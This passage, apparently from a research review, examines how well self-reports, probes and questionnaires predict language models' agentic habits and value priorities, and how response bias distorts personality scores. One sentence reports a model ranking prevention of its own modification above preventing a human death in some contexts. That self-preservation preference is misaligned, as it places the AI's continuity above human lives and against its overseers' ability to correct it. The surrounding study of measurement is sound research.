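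Contreras also built a 300-item questionnaire around the behaviour of language models instead of human traits, but it did not predict how the models behaved. Asking about things that models actually do doesn't seem to be enough to predict their behaviour.

### Why the probe was closer to behaviour but worse at naming it

The probe's results were more similar to observed behaviour than the self-reports were because the probe was less confident, even though its top answer was wrong more often. On average, the self-reports put 86.6% of their weight on one answer and the probe put 65.1%, while the most common behaviour made up 59.5% of those observed.

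Similarity, as defined earlier, equals the overlap between two distributions:

similarity = Σ min(p(a), q(a))

Suppose an agent shows four behaviours at rates of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A confident measure assigns a probability of 0.9 to its top answer and 0.1 to its second. A hedged measure assigns 0.65, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.1 to its four answers. Each measure may either identify the most common behaviour correctly or swap it with the second most common.

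| Measure | Similarity when right | Similarity when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Hedged | 0.95 | 0.55 |

If the confident measure is right 45.7% of the time, its average similarity is 0.48. The hedged measure averages 0.66 even if it is right only 28.3% of the time. An even split over the four behaviours, which contains no information about the agent, would score 0.65.

The same thing happened in the real data, where uniformly random answers scored 0.581, higher than either the probe or the self-reports. The probe's advantage in similarity is therefore not evidence that it detected the models' habits.

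### Emoji and impossible requests

For emoji and other decorative symbols, the probe identified the most common behaviour in each of the four models, with a mean similarity of 0.791, and agreed with the self-report in three.

The three measures gave very different results on conflicting requirements. In every self-report, the models said that they explain the conflict and offer an alternative. Because the self-reports all gave this one answer, their published similarity to another measure equals the weight that measure gives to the same answer. These similarities imply that the four models did this in about 25% of the cases where a conflict arose (9% for GPT-OSS 120B and 27% to 33% for the Gemma models), and that the probe gave it a weight of 9%. In all four models, the probe's top answer differed from both the most common behaviour and the self-report.

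The probe was sometimes more accurate than the self-reports. It correctly identified when each of the four models usually asks the user questions, while the self-reports were wrong for all four. According to 91.4% of the self-reports across the 14 models, the model asks questions both before and after its first substantive answer. The agents did so in 15.9% of cases.

### Summed against averaged scores

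The probe's top answer also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the token scores. Summing and averaging the log-probabilities gave the same top answer on only 30.4% of axes, not much more than expected by chance. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figure was 13.0%.

The descriptions differ greatly in length, so correcting for length can change which one scores highest. On one axis, "Presents one output or approach" is compared with a 17-word description of offering several options and then settling the choice.

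Song and colleagues used the average because sums favour short descriptions, but averaging can favour long ones. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared singular verbs that took two tokens with plural forms that took one. After the early stages of training, the two-token verb always had the higher average, probably because the second token is easy to predict from the first. Long descriptions also contain many words that are easy to predict from the ones before them.

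No standard correction clearly solves this. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring models during training, judging each by whether it gave a steady signal clearly above chance. Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of characters won only 55% of its comparisons in small models. Subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question, which corrects for phrases that are likely in any context, separated small models from chance well but tracked their progress poorly.

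These choices can change which model appears better. Two evaluation setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders, although the setups differed in several ways besides length correction. In that study, Qian and colleagues found that the probe's basic format, scoring full answers without showing the alternatives, worked better than lettered options, especially in small models. Those benchmarks had correct answers to use as a standard. For the habits, observed behaviour could be that standard, but Song and colleagues don't report how often the summed scores matched it.

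### How stable the observed habits are

A questionnaire or probe can predict an agent's habits only if those habits persist across different sets of tasks. To check whether they do, the researchers repeatedly split the 86 tasks in half, built a profile of each model from each half, and matched each profile from one half to the most similar profile from the other. The two profiles came from the same model 89.9% of the time and from the same model family every time. With only nine tasks in one set and 77 in the other, the figures were 80.2% and 98.9%.

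The two halves of each model's data had a mean similarity of 0.911, compared with 0.479 between the 14 models' self-reports and their behaviour. Noise in the observed profiles therefore explains little of the mismatch.

An agent with a stable profile can still work differently from task to task. For example, an agent that asks questions first on 50% of tasks would show the same rate in both halves if the tasks were split in two. Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, studied six agent systems on software tasks and found that consistency across tasks can differ from consistency across repeated attempts at one task. All *AgentHabit* runs also used the same tools and user simulator, so the habits might differ with other tools or a less patient user.

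### Changing habits with prompts

Song and colleagues next tried to change the habits by adding an instruction to the system prompt for each axis, telling Gemma 4 12B or 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour. Averaged over the 23 axes, the rate of the requested behaviour rose from 3.3% to 21.5% in the 12B model and from 3.6% to 23.0% in the 31B model. A few instructions accounted for most of the increase, and the median rise was only 8.1 percentage points in the 12B model and 5.8 in the 31B model. The table gives examples for the 12B model.

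| Requested behaviour | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss a different topic from the one requested | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| Use decorative symbols throughout | 3.2% | 96.5% |
| Question the user before and after the first answer | 6.1% | 61.6% |
| Search the web only after the first answer | 4.7% | 28.3% |
| Cite sources throughout | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Leave out parts that depend on missing information | 1.6% | 1.6% |

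The rates count every trajectory, including those where the situation never arose, so a low rate doesn't always mean that the model ignored the instruction. For example, an agent can only explain that a request is impossible if it gets an impossible request, and it can only restore a forgotten requirement after a reminder if the user reminds it.

Most instructions had limited side effects. In the 12B model, the distributions on the other 22 axes moved by an average of 0.101 in total variation distance, similar to the 0.089 between two halves of an unaltered model's data. The instruction to discuss a different topic had a much larger average side effect of 0.502, as one would expect when an agent abandons the task.

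### Training on another model's trajectories

The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B on trajectories from Claude Opus 5, the model whose profile was furthest from Gemma's. They trained one version to reproduce Opus's trajectories (supervised fine-tuning) and another to prefer them to Gemma's on the same tasks (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). On 17 held-out tasks, Gemma's similarity to Opus went from 0.604 to 0.601 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.607 after DPO. Neither change was statistically significant, and no single axis changed significantly after correction for multiple testing.

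However, the training was light, adjusting only a small set of added weights over 27 steps for supervised fine-tuning and 75 for DPO. The result is good evidence that this amount of training didn't transfer Opus's habits, but it shows little about what longer training would do.

Another experiment did make a model behave more like its teacher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on 200 customer-service trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how similarly two agents choose optional tools, order their tool calls and reuse the results. After fine-tuning, Qwen's average similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

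About two-thirds of the gain came from how the model reused tool results, where its similarity to Claude rose from 0.73 to 0.99. Its similarity to DeepSeek R1 also rose on that measure, so some of the gain probably reflects better tool use in general. Fine-tuning can evidently change some of an agent's habits much more than others, since agreement with Claude on optional tools rose only from 0.55 to 0.60. Yang and colleagues also used a narrower set of tasks and an older model, which may have had more to learn about using tools.

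Song and colleagues don't report probe scores or self-reports for the prompted or fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether either measure would have changed with behaviour. This would be easy to test, because Gemma 4 12B was one of the four probed models. The instruction about decorative symbols would be a poor choice for the test, because it mentions emoji and could make a description containing that word more probable whatever the agent does. An instruction that failed to change behaviour would be more informative. If telling the model to leave out parts that depend on missing information raised the probe's score for that behaviour while the observed rate stayed at 1.6%, the probe would be detecting the instruction rather than the habit.

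## Value conflicts posed as questions and as tasks to carry out

A more direct test of a model's values than studying its working habits is to ask it which of two conflicting values should take priority, then see which one it follows when it has to do something. In earlier versions of this test, the "action" was still text. The studies below all base their results on generated answers or recorded actions rather than log-probabilities.

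### Chosen actions and written advice

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares the values that models state with the actions they choose. Its framework, ValueActionLens, covers 132 combinations of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as health and religion. For each combination and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

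The models rated how far they agreed with a value in a given setting, then separately chose between two actions. The researchers used eight wordings for each task, averaged the answers, and reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree". They then used an F1 score to measure how well the ratings matched the choices. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lowest, at 0.179. Several models scored lower on African and Asian countries. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda.

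These scores make the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's stated value and chosen action conflicted in only 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5%. The researchers coded "disagree" as 1, and with that coding the standard F1 score ignores every case in which a model endorsed a value and also chose the matching action:

F1 = 2 × (both disagree) / [2 × (both disagree) + mismatches]

Suppose that, across the 7,392 cases, a model rejects a value in both tasks 20 times and gives conflicting answers 160 times. Its answers match in 97.8% of cases, but its F1 score is only 0.20. A low F1 score can therefore mean that a model rarely rejects any value.

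A model can also choose an action for reasons other than the value the action is meant to express, as in the earlier scenario about elderly parents. For example, a model that rejects social power might still choose to take charge of the family's health care because doing so protects their health.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* replaces the choice with written advice. Its framework, VALDI, contains 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance, none of which mentions a value. For each scenario, the model first states whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then writes a reply, either directly or after four steps of reasoning. Judge models rate the reply on each of the ten values using the same three-point scale. The paper measures agreement with macro-F1, the average F1 score across the three labels.

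Reasoning about values doesn't reliably bring models' advice closer to the stated values. GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it replied directly and 0.422 when it reasoned first, while random labels would score about 0.30. In a comparison on 500 scenarios, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.477 to 0.498.

Some of the mismatch probably arises because replies omit values, not because they contradict the model's stated positions. Those positions can include encouraging seven values, but a short reply to a worried user can hardly express all seven, and VALDI counts a missing value as neutral. GPT-4o's direct replies differed from its stated positions by an average of about a third of a step per value, where one step separates "encourage" from "neutral". A reply that expressed only four of the seven values would produce a gap of nearly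 that size. Judge errors also add to the mismatch, since the judge's chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was about 0.62.

In attempts to close the gap, rewriting the finished reply worked better than correcting the reasoning. However, the rewriting system found errors using the same judge that scored the results, so some of the improvement may only be a better fit to that judge.

### Conflicts inside a working environment

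For *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 394 environments, which are small programs with their own data and tools, and wrote 4,335 tasks for agents to carry out in them. Each task sets two values from the same psychological inventory against each other. The 28 inventories include Schwartz's values and the five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), but also personality traits and symptoms of personality disorders, so "value" is used very broadly here.

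The task description is a plain work instruction that doesn't mention any values or dilemma. The agent discovers the conflict only while doing the work. In a conflict between care and authority, for example, a written policy might require the agent to reject a request, while the records show that rejecting it would cause someone serious hardship.

Each task has two reference trajectories, one for each value. Each lists checkpoints, which are the actions an agent guided by that value would take and the evidence those actions would leave. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the tasks, and psychologists checked every one and repaired or rewrote the poor ones. In a blind test, a majority of six psychologists matched 95% of 240 reference trajectories to the right value.

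Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, turned the checkpoints into a rubric. Each rubric item has a weight w from 1 to 5 and describes what earns a score y of 0, 1 or 2. DeepSeek V3.2 also applied the rubric to the agents' trajectories, scoring the two values separately:

adherence = 10 × Σ w y / (2 Σ w)

If a value has two items with weights 3 and 1, and the agent scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second, its adherence to that value is 10 × 7/8, or 8.75.

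The value with the higher adherence wins the task, and a tie gives each value half a win. Dong and colleagues then ranked the values with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value v a strength θ such that

P(v beats u) = θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ)

A value with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of their conflicts. The method accounts for the strength of each value's opponents but ignores the margin of each win, so 6.1 to 6.0 counts as much as 9 to 2.

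The researchers first ran 14 models in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls. The models had similar profiles. Among the moral foundations, loyalty had the highest average adherence (8.01) and purity the lowest (5.04). Among Schwartz's values, security ranked first and benevolence ranked near the bottom, although benevolence usually ranks high in questionnaires. Its low ranking here may reflect the tasks more than the models, because an agent that manages records in a simulated workplace has few close relationships in which to show benevolence.

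### The same conflicts as multiple-choice questions

Dong and colleagues also turned the tasks into questions for four models. They combined each task description and its background in one prompt, with behaviours favouring each value as the answer options. An appendix gives the resulting rankings for the moral foundations and for the inventory's six dimensions of need for closure, which is a person's desire for firm answers and dislike of ambiguity. The table shows the top-ranked value in each format and the Spearman correlations calculated from the published ranks.

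| Model | Top moral foundation: question / task | Correlation | Top dimension of need for closure: question / task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Care / loyalty | 0.70 | Order / predictability | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Authority / care | −0.10 | Order / order | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Care / fairness | 0.20 | Order / closed-mindedness | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | Loyalty / fairness | −0.10 | Order / predictability | 0.37 |

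The mean correlation is 0.20, and the top value was the same in one of the eight comparisons. We would expect random rankings to share a top value in one or two. On this evidence, a model's answers to questions about a conflict barely predict how it will rank the same values when it carries out tasks.

The evidence is thin, though. The largest inventory has 66 values, which form 2,145 possible pairs, so 4,335 tasks spread over 28 inventories can't include many for each of those pairs. The five moral foundations form only ten pairs. The published scores also suggest small numbers of tasks. Adherence to predictability was exactly 8.13 in three different combinations of model and agent software, which would be unlikely if each score averaged many tasks. In repeated runs, the same value won 90.6% of the time. That is stable for one task, but if a ranking rests on ten or fifteen tasks, the winning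 value in one or two of them could change between runs.

The models also agreed with one another within each format more than each agreed with itself across formats. On need for closure, the rankings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 correlated with one another at 0.71 to 1.00 as questions and at 0.77 to 0.83 as tasks, but each model's own two rankings correlated at only 0.09, 0.66 and 0.37, respectively. If each model had its own priorities and acted differently from what it said, the three would have no particular reason to change in the same way. Something about the two formats more likely shifted all their rankings in the same direction.

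### What the theorem proves

Dong and colleagues also offer a theorem that agent values and language-model values are not identical. It treats questions and tasks as two channels, each of which turns a model's output into evidence about values. Let ν be the probability distribution of that evidence. A value profile is then the average score under every possible bounded scoring rule f:

V(f) = ∫ f dν

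By the theorem, two channels have the same profile exactly when they have the same distribution of evidence. The proof uses a permitted scoring rule that gives 1 if a given event occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of that event. If two channels have the same average under every permitted rule, they must also have the same probability for every event.

The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show that the two distributions differ. The theorem also sets a much stricter standard than anyone needs in practice. If a model favors care over authority in 70% of questions and 80% of tasks, the profiles are not identical in the theorem's sense, but care comes first in both. The same theorem would apply to two wordings of one question. So any evidence that what agents do differs from what models say has to come from the experiments.

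### Other reasons for the mismatch

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the conflict is stated in the questions, but the model has to discover it in the tasks. A model that would choose care over authority when it sees both options might follow the policy in a task because it never opened the record that mentions the hardship. Its priorities may be the same in both settings, and it may only have missed the conflict. Adding a sentence to the task that spells out the two courses of action would test this.

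A model's ability could also affect its adherence scores. Qwen3 30B, one of the smaller models, had the lowest average adherence of all 14 models on three of the four inventories that the paper highlights. The rubric scores both sides of every conflict, so a model that preferred one value should lose points on one side and gain them on the other. Consistently low scores suggest that the agent did less of the work that the rubric rewards. The judge is instructed not to count failure as support for either value, but an agent still gets no points for a check it skips.

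Judge error is a less convincing explanation. Three psychologists scored 100 trajectories with the same rubrics, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.91. They agreed with the judge on which value the agent favoured, or that it favoured neither, in 92 of them. Errors at that rate could swap neighbouring ranks but probably wouldn't erase a strong correlation. However, the psychologists had to apply the rubrics as written, so their agreement doesn't show that the rubrics, which were used for the tasks but not the multiple-choice questions, measure the right thing.

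Log-probabilities would help here because all the models ran at temperature 0, so their answers don't show how close each choice was. DeepSeek V3.2 has open weights, so researchers could read its option probabilities on the multiple-choice version. They could then check whether its answers and actions disagreed mainly when the decision was close, as stated reasons and estimated priorities did in Freedman and Toni's experiment. If they also disagreed when the model was nearly certain, close decisions would be a much weaker explanation for the gap.

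### How the harness changes the profile

An agent also depends on its harness, the software that gives the model instructions, passes it information and carries out its tool calls. Dong and colleagues compared ReAct with three widely used harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 in three or four harnesses each and kept everything else the same.

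Adherence varied by more than 1 point on the ten-point scale for 74% of the 93 combinations of model and value, and by more than 2 points for 26%. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 0.31, so chance explains few of these changes. GPT-5.4's discomfort with ambiguity rose from 4.08 in ReAct to 8.48 in Codex.

The effects also differed between models. The Codex harness lowered closed-mindedness in GPT-5.4 from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised it in Kimi K2.5 from 4.18 to 7.67, so researchers can't measure a harness's effect on one model and subtract it from the scores of another.

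The harness results give a baseline for comparing questions with tasks. Based on the published ranks, a model's ranking in ReAct correlated with its ranking in another harness at an average of 0.60 for the moral foundations and 0.39 for need for closure. The correlations between questions and tasks averaged 0.18 and 0.23, for a partly different set of models. Turning a question into a task seems to change the ranking more than replacing the harness does, but results for the same model also differ considerably between harnesses, so no questionnaire could predict both sets of results well.

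### Telling the agent which values to put first

The researchers then tried to change the rankings. For each model, they chose an order of the five moral foundations that was very different from its usual one. They wrote this order into a skill file, a set of instructions that the harness makes available to the agent. The file also included definitions, rules for resolving conflicts and worked examples. For comparison, they put the same material into an ordinary prompt.

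The paper reports that skill files put an average of 3.7 of the five values at exactly the intended rank, compared with 1.3 for prompts. But the first figure uses the best harness for each model, while the second comes from ReAct alone. Skill files still worked better when both versions were in the same harness, averaging 2.7 compared with 1.0 for prompts across all seven such combinations. GPT-5.4 in Codex followed the intended order perfectly.

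The skill files were much less effective on Schwartz's ten values. The intended order was nearly the reverse of the original rankings, so the average correlation between them across these seven combinations started at −0.88. With the skill files, the average rose to −0.24, and the correlation was still negative in six of the seven. All the skill files for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 put security last, yet it came first in three of their five combinations. Security also ranked high in *STONIC* whichever scorer the researchers used, so it may be an unusually firm priority. Alternatively, the tasks may be hard to complete without careful, security-minded work.

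A successful skill file may not change a model's values at all. The file tells the agent to put care before authority, and an agent that complies may only be following instructions, as it would if asked to write in French. Removing the file would presumably restore the old ranking. The distinction may matter little to someone deploying the agent, because the agent behaves differently as long as the file is there. It matters more to a developer who wants to know what the model will do under someone else's instructions.

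### The job around the question

Changing the context can shift models' answers even without tools or instructions about values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same choices as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason at some length before choosing.

In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has cooler people or a higher life expectancy. The researchers compared each model's choices on each trait between every pair of contexts and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B also had a rate of 37%, but paraphrasing the question produced significant differences in only 10% of its comparisons, and changing the temperature did so in 5%. Researchers who check only paraphrases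 can therefore wrongly conclude that a model's preferences are stable.

In the second experiment, the models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including saving a life in a particular region, receiving money, a nuclear war and an AI avoiding shutdown. From these choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome in each context. The overall rankings barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

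The utilities also imply exchange rates, such as how much money is worth as much to the model as one life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This somewhat overstates the typical change, since noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest. Between two contexts, rates differed by a factor of 1.55 on average. Exchange rates become very unstable when a utility is close to zero, which may explain why the rates for a few pairs changed by a factor of 38 or more.

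The correlation of 0.96 is compatible with the much lower ones between harnesses because the two studies ranked very different things. A model will rank a nuclear war below a gift of $100 in almost any context, and a list with many gaps that large will keep its order. A model would normally endorse care, fairness and loyalty alike, so small changes can reorder them. Statements about "the model's values" are therefore safest when they concern large differences. Anyone claiming that a model ranks fairness above loyalty needs to specify the harness and the kind of task, and preferably show that the order holds across several of each.

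Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a context changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects. A model drafting a Reddit post may choose what a Reddit user would choose. Either way, results from one context may not hold in another. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts, which included the bare question.

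## Agreeing whatever the question says: response bias in 56 models

Question wording, option order and context explain some of the disagreements between measures described so far. Response bias is a related problem, but it can shift the scores on a whole questionnaire in one direction. If agreement always counts towards a trait, a model that agrees with everything will get a high score whether or not it has the trait.

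Psychologists guard against response bias by mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, so a respondent who agrees with both is probably reacting to the answer scale rather than the items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used this idea to test 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open-weight, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

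The models took 29 instruments that large groups of people had already taken. Five were the Big Five scales of a 300-item personality inventory, and 24 measured willingness to take risks. Most of the risk instruments were questionnaires, but some were tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. In the lottery tasks, the keying depends on whether the riskier lottery is option A or option B. The models answered each item in a new conversation, with no randomness.

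### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues treat each answer x as the sum of a few parts:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is the same for every item and can be positive or negative. The last term, ε, is noise.

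The noise mostly cancels out when a researcher averages over many items. That leaves two averages for each respondent, F for the forward-keyed items and R for the reverse-keyed ones, with the answers left as the respondent gave them:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait raises one average and lowers the other, while the bias raises both. If trait and bias are independent across respondents, with variances σ²(θ) and σ²(b), the covariance of the two averages is

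Cov(F, R) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

So when respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation is negative. When they differ mainly in bias, the same respondents are high on both, and the correlation is positive. Both averages have the variance σ²(θ) + σ²(b), which gives the correlation ρ and the share of the variation that comes from bias:

ρ = [σ²(b) − σ²(θ)] / [σ²(b) + σ²(θ)]

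bias share = σ²(b) / [σ²(θ) + σ²(b)] = (1 + ρ) / 2

The correlations for people and models had opposite signs on all five traits.

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

By the formula above, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models, most of them small, gave the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations fall to between +.55 and +.74, and bias still accounts for roughly 78–87% of the variation between models.

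### Larger and proprietary models

The open-weight models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Larger ones were slightly less biased, but the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was not statistically significant for any of them.

The ten proprietary models, which included Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok models, did better. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism. A single person's answers are noisy, which makes the models look too good, so Meyer and colleagues also compare them with the average of all the people. The models were more biased than that average on every trait, but averaging thousands of people also cancels real biases that run in opposite directions,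 which makes the models look too bad. The true gap is probably somewhere between the two results.

Ten models are too few for firm conclusions. About half the models in the panel behind the headline shares have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, so those shares may not reflect the bias of the models most people use.

### Consistent answers can come from bias

Researchers often defend a questionnaire score by showing that a model answers related items consistently. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items n and the average correlation r between pairs of items:

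α = n r / [1 + (n − 1) r]

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61. Ten such items would have an alpha of 0.94, which psychologists would call excellent. On balanced instruments, which have about as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with apparent consistency at −0.95 in models, compared with −0.41 in people.

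The measurement equation explains the pattern. Before calculating alpha, researchers reverse the answers to reverse-keyed items so that a high number always means more of the trait. A model's bias then raises its scores on forward-keyed items and lowers them on reverse-keyed ones. In a balanced ten-item scale, 20 pairs of items have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying. If models differ only in bias, same-keyed pairs correlate positively and opposite-keyed pairs negatively, so the average correlation is just below zero. People's answers stay consistent on balanced scales because the trait still makes their scores on the items correlate.

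Misread negations can't account for the result. Reverse-keyed items often contain words like "not", which language models handle unreliably, so Meyer and colleagues repeated the personality analysis using only reverse-keyed items without negation. The correlations between forward and reverse averages changed by −0.03 to +0.08.

The tasks are weaker evidence than the questionnaires. In one set of gambles, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. People tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. A model that did the same would tend to choose the same position in both cases, which would look like a bias toward that position.

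### How a change in bias can pass for a change in values

Suppose a model's trait level is 3.2 on a five-point scale and its bias is 0.1. Fine-tuning then raises the bias to 0.6 without changing the trait. The expected answer to a forward-keyed item rises from 3.3 to 3.8. The expected answer to a reverse-keyed item rises from 2.9 to 3.4, so its score falls from 3.1 to 2.6 once the researcher reverses the answers for scoring.

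| Items in the scale | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed only | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Reverse-keyed only | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Equal numbers of each | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A researcher with the first scale would report that fine-tuning strengthened the trait, and one with the second would report that it weakened it. In general, if a share p of the items is reverse-keyed,

score = θ + (1 − 2p) b

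so a few reverse-keyed items are only a partial safeguard. With 20% of them, the same fine-tuning would still raise the score by 0.3.

The two raw averages also show whether the trait or the bias changed. Half their difference, plus the midpoint, estimates the trait, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. In the example, the trait estimate is 3.2 both times, while the bias estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.6. Anyone who has given a model a balanced questionnaire before and after an intervention can run this check on the existing answers. Meyer and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so the example shows what could happen but not how often it does.

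Scoring errors can defeat the purpose of balancing. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, rescored an earlier comparison of models that imitated survey respondents. Thirteen of the 68 items were reverse-keyed, and the corrected scoring reversed both the models' and the humans' answers to these items before comparing them. The correction changed the models' ranking but not the main conclusion that models don't replace human respondents.

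Schwartz's value questionnaires pose a different problem because all their items are forward-keyed. Subtracting the model's average rating removes a bias that affects all ten values equally, but it also removes any real rise across all ten. It doesn't correct a bias that is stronger for some values than for others.

### Which way the bias runs

Meyer and colleagues found that some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, whereas acquiescence would make models lean towards agreement.

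More recent models vary in the same way. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer work-psychology questions as particular employees. They averaged agreement over forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items and compared the result with the average for 263 real employees. The models ranged from 0.54 human standard deviations below the human average (Claude Sonnet 5) to 1.26 above it (Nova 2 Lite). Twenty-nine agreed more than the employees did, but all six Claude models agreed less. Since the models were playing employees, some of the variation could reflect how they portray employees.

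Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the bias in yes/no questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Five models first chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", then answered the same question in other forms, including "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

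Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish. In English, the models answered "no" to plain yes/no questions 31% to 203% more often than they chose the equivalent named option. When the question asked whether they disagreed, four of the five models also answered "no" more often than they chose the equivalent named option.

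However, that baseline is the wrong one for the "disagree" question, where "no" means accepting the first option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version but answered "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,390 times. All five models said "no" less often there than their neutral choices implied. A simpler test is to compare the "agree" and "disagree" questions directly. A consistent model's two "yes" rates should add up to 100%, and so average 50%. Braun's published counts for English give these rates:

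| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this test, four models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. The neutral version may also have been biased, because it always listed the same option first. On one task, about caps on liability, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option for nearly all of about 1,250 clauses and was right only 50% of the time. The plain yes/no form produced far more "no" answers and raised accuracy to 80%, so at least some of the extra "no" answers were corrections.

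Braun's data show at least that rewording a question changes the answers a lot, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. The direction of the change depends on which versions one compares. It also depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes/no questions about what follows from words such as "probably", and found that some leaned strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". Only nine did better than chance on both the questions where "yes" was right and those where "no" was.

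### Probabilities contain the same bias

Response bias is part of the model's probability distribution, so reading the option probabilities does not avoid it. If a model puts extra probability on "agree" whatever the item says, that extra probability shows up in both the token scores and the sampled answers.

Meyer and colleagues checked this on the open-weight models by reading next-token scores instead of having the models generate answers. They also varied whether the model could see earlier items and whether the answer scale ran forwards or backwards. In all ten conditions, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency was still between −0.83 and −0.95.

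Agreement between the measures doesn't rule out response bias. Contreras's correlation of .999 between probability-weighted scores and sampled averages would be just as high if both contained the same bias.

*RBCorr* corrects the probabilities themselves. It averages the log-probability of each option over many questions, treats any difference between those averages as bias, and adjusts every answer to remove it. This works when each option is correct equally often, which may not be true of a values questionnaire. If most of the items describe kindness and honesty, a model may favour "agree" because it agrees with them, and the correction would erase a real preference along with the bias. Balanced keying helps here too, because a model that answers by content will then agree with about half the items.

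### What reversed items and reversed options can remove

As with the census questions, averaging over both option orders cancels a model's preference for a number or position. But a model that favours agreement itself will agree in either order, so only a reverse-keyed item will expose that bias.

| Source of the error | Averaging both option orders | Balancing forward and reverse items |
|---|---|---|
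| Preference for a number or position | Cancels | Cancels |
| Tendency to agree | Remains | Cancels |
| Choosing the answer that sounds best | Remains | Remains |
| Giving the middle answer to everything | Remains | Remains |

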